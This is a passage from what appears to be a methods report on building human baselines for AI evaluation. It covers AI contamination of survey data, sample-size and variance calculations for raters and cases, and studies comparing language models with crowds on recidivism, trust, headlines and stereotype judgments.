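Even a well-chosen crowd is a poor human baseline if some of its answers come from AI. The main recidivism experiments predate ChatGPT, so they don't have this problem. In newer studies, AI answers can make an AI system look more human than it is. Suppose people agree with a model on 70 percent of cases. If 8 percent of raters copy that model's answers, measured agreement rises to 72 percent. If a third do, it rises to 80 percent. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that language model use approaches one third in text-heavy paid online tasks.

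In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a language model, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that run a platform account on their own. They argue that critics have shown that agents can complete surveys, but haven't shown that large numbers of agents are working undetected inside managed panels. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

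In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied survey participants who get outside help with their answers. In July and August 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 19 percent.

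Flagged participants also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from unflagged participants. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms. These differences may be weak evidence about AI, because 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all of the unflagged participants came from Prolific. The comparison is largely between two platforms, one of which had many careless workers. Xu and Malkin note that the flagged participants may have clicked at random on the multiple-choice questions.

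Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer, though estimates conflict. The study of ten platforms flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk as agents or bots, and 1 percent or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests older scripts more than modern language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a test and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of people would have a 29 percent chance of flagging none of 124, so the respondents flagged on the other platforms could all be false alarms. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

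*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by contrast, reports that between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed its tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and people fail them as often online as in person, about 4 percent of participants on the platform with the lowest failure rate were agents. But people online may fail more often because they are inattentive, which would make the real share smaller. The two studies used different tests, so a researcher can't assume that a platform is free of agents because one test detected almost none.

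### What detection can do

Simple measures catch people who aren't trying to hide their AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none out of 50, compared with 4 out of 50 without the request. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the request is easy to add. When they tested AI agents that control a web browser, the agents often identified themselves as AI or refused to answer, so asking participants directly whether they are AI is worthwhile. An agent told to lie would be harder to catch.

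Blocking copy and paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk. Of the 51 people in that condition, 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14 percent sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the recording.

Most of these methods for detecting AI use rely on written answers, but a recidivism rater only clicks yes or no. A rater could photograph the screen, ask a chatbot and click its answer without pasting anything. Researchers can add an open question, such as asking for the reason behind one prediction, and record whether raters copy the vignettes, but these checks would still miss someone who uses AI this way only for the yes-or-no answers.

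Sinha says that Prolific's tool detects AI-generated text with 98.7 percent precision. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really came from AI, so it doesn't show how many AI answers the tool missed. If eight participants use AI and a tool flags four of them and no one else, its precision is 100 percent, but the other four remain in the data.

### What studies report

Many papers give little detail about who was in the crowd. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines for general-purpose AI models. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often call their models "super-human". *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their work for the common fault of claiming that a model beats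 the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. The checklist covers designing and running a baseline as well as reporting it, so researchers can use it while they are still planning whom to recruit.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 conference papers from the neighbouring field of computational linguistics in which people judged long texts written by AI. They checked each paper for 20 details and expected most to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported seven. Half of the papers that described their raters said the raters were experts, and 13 percent used the papers' own authors.

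| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of raters reported | 77% |
| Any information about who the raters were | 71% |
| Recruitment platform reported | 35% |
| Payment reported | 29% |
| Low-quality answers filtered out | 6% |

Some papers had no platform to report because they recruited students or colleagues, so the 35 percent figure overstates the problem. Mei and colleagues gave papers credit for any information at all, which means their other figures understate it. Only 12 percent of the papers that described their raters reported the raters' gender.

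Researchers increasingly use crowdsourced ratings to check whether a language model can replace human judges, but Mei and colleagues saw no clear improvement in reporting among the papers that did this. A useful report would give the platform and dates, the eligibility rules and quotas, and the number of people in each group before and after every check. It would also include the unweighted answers next to the weighted ones, so readers interested in jurors or defendants could apply different weights.

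## How many raters and cases a comparison needs

A crowd drawn from the right population can still be too small. The number of answers it gives is a poor guide to its precision, because answers that share a rater or a defendant partly repeat each other. In each wave of Dressel and Farid's experiment, 400 raters gave 20,000 answers. A rater who predicts reoffending too readily does so in all 50 of their answers, and a defendant with a long record gets a "yes" from most of the 20 people who read about him.

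### Three sources of variation

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a crowd says "yes, this person will reoffend". With other raters or other defendants, the result would have been somewhat different. Its variance is approximately

case variance / cases + rater variance / raters + residual variance / answers

Case variance measures how much defendants differ in the share of people who would say yes about them. Rater variance measures how much people differ in their general tendency to say yes. Residual variance is everything else, including one rater's particular reaction to one defendant. The standard error is the square root of the total.

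This version assumes that every rater judges the same number of cases and every case gets the same number of raters. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, give a general formula for data where these numbers vary. In their example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, differences between films add about 56,200 times as much to the variance as they would if every rating were independent.

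Published figures allow a rough estimate for the recidivism experiment. When yes and no are about equally common, the answers have a variance of 0.25. Two raters disagreed about the same defendant roughly 29 percent of the time, which implies a case variance of about 0.10. If raters' general tendency to say yes has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rater variance is 0.01, which leaves about 0.14. The variance of the crowd's average is then

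0.10 / 1,000 + 0.01 / 400 + 0.14 / 20,000 = 0.00013

The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. Treating all 20,000 answers as independent would give 0.35 points, less than a third of that. The crowd's average is about as precise as an average of 1,900 independent answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that naive standard errors in tests of language models can also be too small by a factor of three or more.

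Most of the 1.1 points comes from the choice of defendants. That choice matters less when a crowd and a tool judge the same people and the researcher analyzes the difference case by case. If a defendant looks risky to both, his record raises both rates and has little effect on the difference between them.

### When to add cases and when to add raters

The best way to improve precision depends on which variance is largest. In the estimate above, defendants account for 40 percent of the variance in answers and raters for 4 percent. Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, analyzed 2.6 million ratings of first impressions of 120 faces, on traits such as trustworthiness. In that study, raters accounted for more of the variance (29 percent) than faces did (10 percent).

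The table applies these percentages to three designs with 5,000 answers each. It gives the standard error of the crowd's average as a fraction of the standard deviation of individual answers.

| Design | Predictions of reoffending | Impressions of faces |
|---|---|---|
| 50 raters, 100 cases | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| 50 raters, 200 cases | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| 100 raters, 100 cases | 0.067 | 0.063 |

For predictions of reoffending, doubling the cases reduces the standard error by 23 percent, while doubling the raters reduces it by only 4 percent. For judgments of faces, extra cases barely help. With 50 raters, the standard error can't fall below √(0.29 / 50), or 0.076, however many faces each rater judges, and only adding raters can lower that limit.

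A researcher can estimate the variances in a small pilot study and then choose the design. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains how to do this for AI evaluations. The researcher can separate a rater's particular reaction to a case from random inconsistency only if the rater judges the case more than once. Hester and colleagues had participants rate every face twice and found that 16 percent of the variance came from particular raters' reactions to particular faces.

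### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates an effect, such as that of a photograph, while accounting for differences between raters and between cases. Its random intercepts adjust for each rater's general severity and for how risky each case looks. Random slopes also allow the effect itself to vary, so that a photograph can change some people's answers more than others'. As *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains, "random" means that the researcher treats the raters or cases as a sample from a larger population they want to draw conclusions about.

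Ignoring variation between raters makes differences between groups of people look too certain, as happened with the offensiveness ratings that Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed. Ignoring variation between cases is just as risky. Suppose 1,000 people judge four photographs of Black men and four of white men, and one of the white men happens to look hostile. The difference between the two sets may be highly significant, and another 1,000 raters would make it more so, but it could disappear with eight new photographs. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial that uses face ratings, says that conclusions from an analysis that ignores variation between stimuli may hold only for the stimuli used. In brain imaging, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that standardized effects often shrank by half or more once the analysis allowed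 for differences between stimuli.

A model with only random intercepts may produce too many false positives. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* simulated data in which the average effect was zero but the effect varied between clusters (a cluster could be one rater's answers). Analyses that ignored this variation found a significant effect in about 20 to 50 percent of the simulations, instead of the intended 5 percent.

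### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Researchers with a fixed number of answers to collect must choose between many items with few raters each and few items with many raters each. A team from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice for tests that judge AI systems against the crowd's answers. In a summary of the findings, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The original paper shows that this advice depends heavily on how researchers score the AI system.

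Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used five datasets of human labels. These covered 107,620 social media comments, 350 chatbot conversations, 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness, and 2,000 tweets about jobs, with two questions about the tweets counted as separate datasets. The researchers fitted a statistical distribution to each dataset and used it to simulate human raters and two AI systems. System A answered as the human raters would, while system B made some additional errors. The researchers then varied the total number of answers and the number of raters per item, and tested whether A did significantly better than B.

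The table shows the smallest total that gave a significant result, with the best number of raters per item in brackets. The first measure is whether a system's most common answer matches the crowd's. The second, total variation, compares the full spread of answers.

| Dataset | Most common answer | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
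| Offensive texts | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

When systems were scored on how well they matched the most common answer, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five datasets. The simulated systems also answered each item several times, and taking a majority vote removed many of B's errors and brought it closer to A. In one simulation with 2,500 answers about toxic comments, A beat B 86 percent of the time with one rater per comment but only 65 percent with ten.

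Having many raters helps mainly when comparing the spread of answers, and even there ten is not a reliable threshold. In the same simulation, A won on that measure 86 percent of the time with one rater, 77 percent with ten and 87 percent with 250.

Some of the best designs also contain very few items. A thousand answers with 120 raters per comment cover only eight comments, and 250 answers with 240 raters per tweet cover one tweet. This can work in a simulation where B's errors are spread across all items. But a real system might be unfair only to defendants with juvenile records, and a test with eight defendants could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues did not try other patterns of error, and they could not afford to collect new ratings to check their results. Each job tweet had only five human labels, so the results for 240 raters depend on the fitted distribution being right.

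Evidence from real ratings partly conflicts with this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of AI systems were more stable when each document got one rating than when half as many documents got two ratings each. The study compared only one rating per document with two, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from dozens per document.

The *Forest vs Tree* simulations also treated answers to different items as independent, although the same person usually judges many items. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each answer. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for this raised the number of answers needed from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and to 1,000 on others. On one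 measure of the spread of answers, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20.

These studies do not directly cover predictions of reoffending scored against arrest records. One answer per defendant can be enough to estimate how accurate individual raters are on average, and the money is usually better spent on more defendants than on more answers for each one. Comparing vote shares with a tool's probabilities requires many raters for each defendant.

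### Differences between groups of raters

A crowd large enough to measure a photograph's effect may be far too small to show whether that effect differs between women and men. Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

Suppose *N* raters are half women and half men, and half of each gender see photographs. The percentage of cases in which a rater says yes has a standard deviation of σ across raters. The overall effect compares two groups of *N*/2 raters, so its standard error is

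√(σ² / (*N*/2) + σ² / (*N*/2)) = 2σ / √*N*

The gender difference is the effect on women minus the effect on men. It involves four groups of *N*/4 raters, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ² / (*N*/4)) = 4σ / √*N*

The standard error of a gender difference is twice that of the overall effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so measuring the difference as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many raters. If the difference is only half as large as the overall effect, the standard error has to be halved again, and the study needs sixteen times as many raters.

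In a crowd of 400 raters with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 1.5 points for the overall effect and 3.0 points for the gender difference. A study has an 80 percent chance of a significant result (80 percent power) when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. With 400 raters, that means an overall effect of 4.2 points or a gender difference of 8.4 points. Detecting a gender difference of 4.2 points would take 1,600 raters, and detecting one of 2.1 points would take 6,400.

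A difference of 2.1 points is quite plausible, and would arise if photographs lowered predictions by 5.25 points for women and 3.15 for men. With 400 raters, the chance of detecting it is only 10 percent. A significant result would also be misleading, because only large estimates reach significance. Significant estimates would average about 7 points, more than three times the true difference.

Unequal groups make the estimate of a difference between them less precise. If only 20 percent of 400 raters were women, as in Kay's samples from Mechanical Turk, the estimate of the gender difference would be about as precise as one from 256 raters split evenly.

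The factor of sixteen does not always apply. If a photograph affects women and has no effect on men, the gender difference is twice the average effect, and detecting either one takes the same number of raters. The first photograph experiment by Mallari and colleagues came close to this pattern, with a gender difference of 2.4 points and an average effect of 1.4 points, but both were small enough to be hard to measure. Even with a standard deviation of 12 points, 80 percent power to detect a difference of 2.4 would take about 3,100 raters across the two conditions, and the experiment had 800.

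Giving each rater more cases helps only a little, because most of the variation comes from differences in how readily people say yes. With 500 cases each instead of 50, the standard deviation of 15 points would fall only to about 13. Showing every rater both versions of a profile, as in the second photograph experiment, helps much more. Judging by that experiment's results, 400 raters would give a standard error of roughly 0.9 points for the gender difference instead of 3.0. But raters may notice the repetition and guess what the study is about.

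### Testing many traits

Researchers often record a dozen facts about each rater, and they can test each one for an effect. A team that tests whether eight traits affect accuracy, false positives and false negatives runs 24 tests. If no trait matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent.

Low power makes the significant results even less trustworthy. If four of the 24 differences are real and the study has a 10 percent chance of detecting each, the team can expect 0.4 real findings and 1.0 false ones, so about five in seven of its significant results would be false.

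Data Colada, a blog about research methods, speculates that many published interactions came from such searches. In its invented example, a researcher gets a p-value of 0.14, splits the participants by their fathers' ages and then gets 0.048.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence through the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 24, or about 0.002). This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5 percent, but it roughly doubles the sample needed for 80 percent power. A study that had a 10 percent chance of finding a real difference would have only a 1 percent chance after the correction.

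Preregistration reduces the number of tests instead. Before collecting data, researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding raters and planned analysis. A team that names the gender difference in advance can test it at the usual threshold and report the other traits as exploratory. After Hester and colleagues found that country and region explained little of how people judged faces, they preregistered the prediction that these factors would explain no more than 8 percent of the variance in a second dataset, and the results showed the same pattern. Preregistration does not make a small study more precise, so *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends calculating the necessary sample size and fixing the analysis plan before human evaluations begin. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, calls for researchers to disclose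 both, along with how they handled multiple tests and related answers.

Partial pooling keeps all the groups in the analysis but moves each group's estimate towards the overall average. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves:

pooled estimate = overall effect + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (group estimate − overall effect)

Here SE is the standard error of the group's estimate and τ² is the variance of the true effects across groups. Noise makes the estimates vary more than the true effects do, so a researcher can estimate τ² by subtracting the average SE² from the variance of the estimates. If the estimates for eight ethnic groups have a variance of 10 and the average SE² is 9, the estimate of τ² is 1.

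Suppose the photograph lowers predictions by 2 points overall and by 9 points in one small group, where the standard error is 3. The weight on that group's result is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so the pooled estimate is a drop of 2.7 points. A larger group with a drop of 4 points and a standard error of 1 gets a weight of 0.5, so its pooled estimate is a drop of 3 points. The small group's estimate moves much closer to the overall average because its result is less precise.

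Mixed-effects models can do this automatically, but they need enough groups to estimate τ² well, so pooling helps little with only two genders. Pooling can also hide a real difference, because if the small group reacts much more strongly than everyone else, the pooled estimate will understate its reaction until the researchers recruit more of its members.

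## Comparing AI models with a crowd

Asking a language model the same question thousands of times costs little, so the human data usually limit how precisely a model can be compared with a crowd. The result also depends on what the researcher measures. A model's predictions can be more accurate than a crowd's but more strongly affected by race, and a model can agree closely with a crowd because it makes the same mistakes.

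### Accuracy, bias and agreement

In the invented example below, a crowd and a model judge 100 profiles. Each profile appears twice, once labelled white and once labelled Black. The crowd's answer is a majority vote, and the label never changes it.

| Profiles | New arrest | Crowd | Model, labelled white | Model, labelled Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 15 | yes | no | yes | yes |
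| 10 | yes | no | no | no |
| 30 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no | yes |

The model is more accurate than the crowd, with 75 percent of its answers right compared with 65 percent. It is also more biased. It predicts reoffending for 50 of the profiles when they are labelled white and 60 when the same profiles are labelled Black, a gap of 10 points, while the crowd has no gap.

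The model and the crowd give the same answer 80 percent of the time. In three-quarters of their disagreements, the model is right and the crowd is wrong, but a researcher who treated the crowd as correct would count every disagreement as an error by the model. A model that copied the crowd would always agree with it but be right only 65 percent of the time. Whether 80 percent agreement is a good result depends on how often a second crowd would agree with the first.

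### Language models on the COMPAS cases

In their 2024 follow-up, Mallari and colleagues tested three language models, all now old, on the 1,000 defendants from Dressel and Farid's experiment. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo read the same vignettes as the crowd and had to answer yes or no. The researchers compared the models' answers with the crowd's majority vote and with COMPAS.

The models were no more accurate than the crowd. On average, their accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's, although as far as the researchers knew, nobody had trained them for this task. About 48 percent of the defendants were arrested again. The crowd and COMPAS predicted reoffending at close to that rate, but all three models predicted it too often. The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants.

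The models gave the same answer as the crowd for 83 to 87 percent of defendants, and the same answer as COMPAS for only 60 to 67 percent. The researchers conclude that the models' choices are much more like people's than like the tool's. That is true of the answers, but the reason may be that the models and the crowd read the same short vignettes, whereas COMPAS had far more information. A simple formula based on age and earlier convictions might also agree with the crowd more than with COMPAS. Comparing the crowd with such a formula would show whether the models' agreement reflects any human-like judgement.

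High agreement with the crowd is also a poor measure of a model's accuracy. If the crowd is right about 67 percent of defendants and a model agrees with it on 85 percent, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 52 to 82 percent. A model with 64 percent accuracy would be right in about 6 of every 15 disagreements, and the crowd would be right in the other 9.

Adding race to the prompt did not consistently raise or lower the models' accuracy. For Hispanic defendants, it made GPT-4o and Llama more accurate and Mistral NeMo less accurate. The researchers also found that knowing race changed the original crowd's decisions about Hispanic defendants by about 6 percent, an effect Dressel and Farid had not looked for. Fewer than 93 of the 1,000 defendants were Hispanic, so that is five or six people at most, and the two waves used different raters.

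Adding a photograph made the models answer yes less often and generally raised their accuracy, but a blank placeholder or a randomly chosen face had much the same effect.

Finally, the researchers gave the models the decisions made by COMPAS or the crowd, and presented the crowd's decisions as coming from experts. This made the models more accurate, and COMPAS helped more than the crowd did. A likely reason is that COMPAS uses facts missing from the vignette, while the crowd's vote mostly repeats what the vignette already suggests. With the extra information, the models were more accurate than the crowd for white and Hispanic defendants but not for Black defendants. This comparison favors the models, because the crowd did not see the COMPAS scores. Also, once a model has seen the crowd's answers, its agreement with them is no longer evidence that it judges as people do.

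### Whom models and people trust

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, looked for demographic bias in decisions about trust. They compared five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5, with about 1,000 people on Prolific. In one of five scenarios, a friend wants to start a business, and the model or person decides how much to lend. The description gives the friend's age, gender and religion, and presents them as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. The other scenarios involve a manager, a donation, a trip guide and a babysitter.

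Lerman and Dover conclude that the models had stronger and more systematic demographic biases than people, mainly in the decisions about money. The table shows their estimates for the loan.

| Change in the friend's description | Effect on the five models' loans | Effect on people's loans |
|---|---|---|
| Man instead of woman | +$1,900 to +$7,700 | −$4,300 |
| Aged 60 instead of 20 | +$10,800 to +$34,700 | −$4,200 |
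| Jewish instead of Christian | +$1,700 to +$13,900 | +$4,500 |
| Muslim instead of Christian | −$6,200 to +$900 | +$3,700 |

None of the human estimates is statistically significant, but they are not small. People's estimated gender effect is larger than that of two of the models and in the opposite direction. The estimates for people are much less precise because only 201 people answered the loan question, compared with about 1,700 runs of each model. If people's answers varied as much as a model's, the smaller sample alone would make the margin of error about three times as wide.

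A rough calculation from the published coefficients gives a 95 percent interval of about −$12,000 to +$3,500 for people's gender effect. People may have had no gender bias, or they may have favoured women by more than any model favoured men. The study therefore doesn't show that people were less biased about gender than the models, though it suggests that they did not share the models' strongest preferences for men. The evidence is better for age, where the same calculation gives an interval of about −$14,000 to +$5,000 for people, and every model's effect is above it.

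The models also reacted more strongly than people to other parts of the description. In the manager scenario, changing the description from low to high competence raised the models' competence ratings by 3.6 points on a five-point scale and people's by 1.6. A larger demographic effect in the models may partly reflect this general sensitivity to the text. In GPT-5's loan decisions, being a man was worth about a third as much as one extra point for competence. In people's decisions, it was worth about as much as one extra point, though this estimate of the gender effect is very uncertain.

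For both models and people, the regression held constant each respondent's own ratings of the friend's competence, benevolence and integrity. If a model rated a Muslim friend lower on integrity and lent less for that reason, the regression would attribute the gap to integrity instead of religion. Comparing average loans without controlling for those ratings would include this indirect bias. The study also used one basic wording for each scenario. The 1,728 planned runs per model consisted of 144 descriptions repeated 12 times, and repetition cannot show whether the effects would hold with a different wording.

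### One person or a group

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 models how likely it was that news headlines were real, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. The correct answers were known, because half of the headlines were genuine and the rest had been altered by replacing one group with another. For example, a headline about men being better off than last year became one about women.

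All 18 models were more accurate than the average person, who was right 55.0 percent of the time. The models ranged from 55.4 to 72.1 percent. But averaging the ratings of eight people gave 61.1 percent, and only seven models were "above human level" by that baseline.

The researchers then gave each group member separate weights for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. This raised the accuracy of a group of eight people to 74.9 percent, above the best single model, GPT-4o. The researchers had to learn the weights from headlines with known answers, which the single models did not have, so this baseline is possible only where some outcomes are available.

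High accuracy again did not guarantee low bias. The researchers checked whether people and models found good news more believable when it concerned white people than African Americans. Averaged over genuine and altered headlines, the gap on a scale from 0 to 100 was 13 points for people and larger for 13 of the 18 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second most accurate model, had the largest gap, at about 34 points.

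Some of this gap may come from knowledge about inequality. White Americans have higher average incomes than Black Americans, for example, so it is reasonable to find a headline reporting this more plausible than one reporting the opposite. The researchers had balanced the headlines, so relying on that knowledge led to mistakes. A large gap on this test is evidence that a model predicts better outcomes for white people, but it doesn't show that the model would treat a white applicant better.

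The models also made more of the same mistakes as one another than people did. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with the Q-statistic:

*Q* = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

Suppose two raters are both right about 50 headlines and both wrong about 26, and each is right about 12 that the other gets wrong. Their *Q* is (50 × 26 − 12 × 12) / (50 × 26 + 12 × 12), or 0.80. If their errors were independent, *Q* would be 0. *Q* averaged 0.86 for pairs of models and 0.39 for pairs of people.

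This is why averaging eight models helped little and left the racial gap in place. Groups that combined people with high-scoring models were more accurate than groups of high-scoring models alone, at 67.8 versus 65.4 percent with simple averages and 81.3 versus 75.2 percent with the learned weights. In the weighted mixed groups, the racial gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is a large improvement, but it does not prove that the bias had disappeared.

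All 18 models are now old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. The difference between the two human baselines does not depend on the models' age, so anyone evaluating a newer model would still have to choose between them.

### A model judge and balanced raters

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, examined whether ChatGPT gave users different answers depending on their names. GPT-4o read pairs of answers to the same request, written for users with different names, and scored whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. A score of 1 meant a harmful stereotype, −1 a reversed one and 0 neither. OpenAI then checked GPT-4o's judgments against those of a crowd.

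The researchers chose about 50 pairs for each type of stereotype and had 40 people on Prolific judge each pair. Half of the raters for gender stereotypes were women. For racial stereotypes, half came from each of the two groups being compared. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's scores followed the raters' average scores. The intervals are approximate and based on the number of pairs.

| Groups compared | Correlation | 95% interval | Same direction |
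|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.92 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.58 | 42% |

For gender stereotypes, the results were similar whether the raters were women or men. GPT-4o was a much less reliable substitute for human raters on racial stereotypes. In one example, two users asked who the fastest man alive was. The answer given to Holly was the Flash, a comic-book hero, and the answer given to Khadijah was the Jamaican sprinter Usain Bolt. GPT-4o scored the difference at 0.88, while the human average was −0.04.

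Eloundou and colleagues note that the Hispanic comparison had only 43 pairs, because GPT-4o had found fewer stereotypes of that kind to choose from. This may have lowered the correlation. But Llama 3.1 405B's correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 on the same pairs, so those ratings were consistent enough for another model to match fairly well.

Even the 0.86 correlation for gender would probably be lower in a random sample, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs from across the range of GPT-4o's scores, including extreme cases. In ordinary chats, GPT-4o found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one pair in a thousand, so nearly all scores in a random sample would be close to zero.

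Averaging also removes most of the differences between individual raters. If one rater's scores had a reliability of 0.20, the average of 40 raters' scores would have a reliability of about 0.91. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.86 with that average would correlate at only about 0.40 with a single rater.

Using equal numbers of Black and white raters gives both groups equal influence on the average score, but the average doesn't show whether the groups agree. The invented scores below come from a crowd balanced this way.

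| Pair of answers | Black raters | White raters | Average of all raters | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model matches the overall average perfectly, but its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with Black raters' scores and −0.89 with white raters'. It also rates the first pair half as severe as Black raters do. Women and men gave similar ratings of gender stereotypes, but Black and white raters could still split in this way over racial ones.

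The group labels also hide differences among raters. The raters came from 48 countries, most often the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, South Africa and Nigeria. A Black rater in Nigeria may not recognize an American stereotype that a Black rater in the United States would notice.

### The alternative annotator test

A correlation does not say whether a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes or no. It compares the model with each human rater in turn:

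1. At least three people and the model judge the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model's answer or that person's answer matches the remaining people better.
3. The researcher calculates how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
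4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of the model.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The margin depends on who the people are. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the other raters better 15 times, the person does so 20 times, and they tie 65 times. The model does at least as well on 80 items and the person on 85, so the person is ahead by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the person is a crowd worker, the model's result is 0.8 standard errors inside the margin and the model does not win (p = 0.20). If the person is an expert who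 gave the same answers, the result is 2.5 standard errors inside the margin and the model wins (p = 0.007).

On nine of the ten datasets in the 2025 experiments, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. Success varied within tasks. When judging images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

The choice of people matters even more when they disagree. Suppose ten people judge a set of comments that insult a minority. Seven always label the comments harmless, three members of the minority always label them harmful, and the model always labels them harmless. The model beats each of the three and ties with each of the seven. Because of the margin, a tie counts as a win, so the model wins against all ten. If the reference group consists of only the three minority members, the model loses to all three.

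Calderon and colleagues prove that for questions with fixed categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. They suggest modifying the design for tasks where minority opinions matter. They also warn that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with poor raters, and recommend reporting how well the raters agreed with one another.

Crowd studies often can't use the original test because each person judges only some of the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that works with such data. It draws a random set of items and three human answers for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's answer. It measures agreement before and after, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The model passes if agreement stays within a margin in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

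By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.89, and if it is 0.20, it may fall to 0.12. The test allows a larger drop where people agree less, and the researchers advise against using it when agreement is below 0.20.

The comparison covered 18 models and 20 datasets, and included newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. Models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when each could use its best prompting method. On a set of images with known labels, nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test on a task with clear answers, but the test can't detect mistakes that a model shares with the crowd, which are a particular danger in predictions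 of reoffending.

Whether a model passes can depend on which raters it is compared with. In DICES-350, a dataset in which people judge whether chatbot conversations are safe, four models passed when compared with all the raters together. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within each of 13 groups of raters defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed when compared with Latinx raters.

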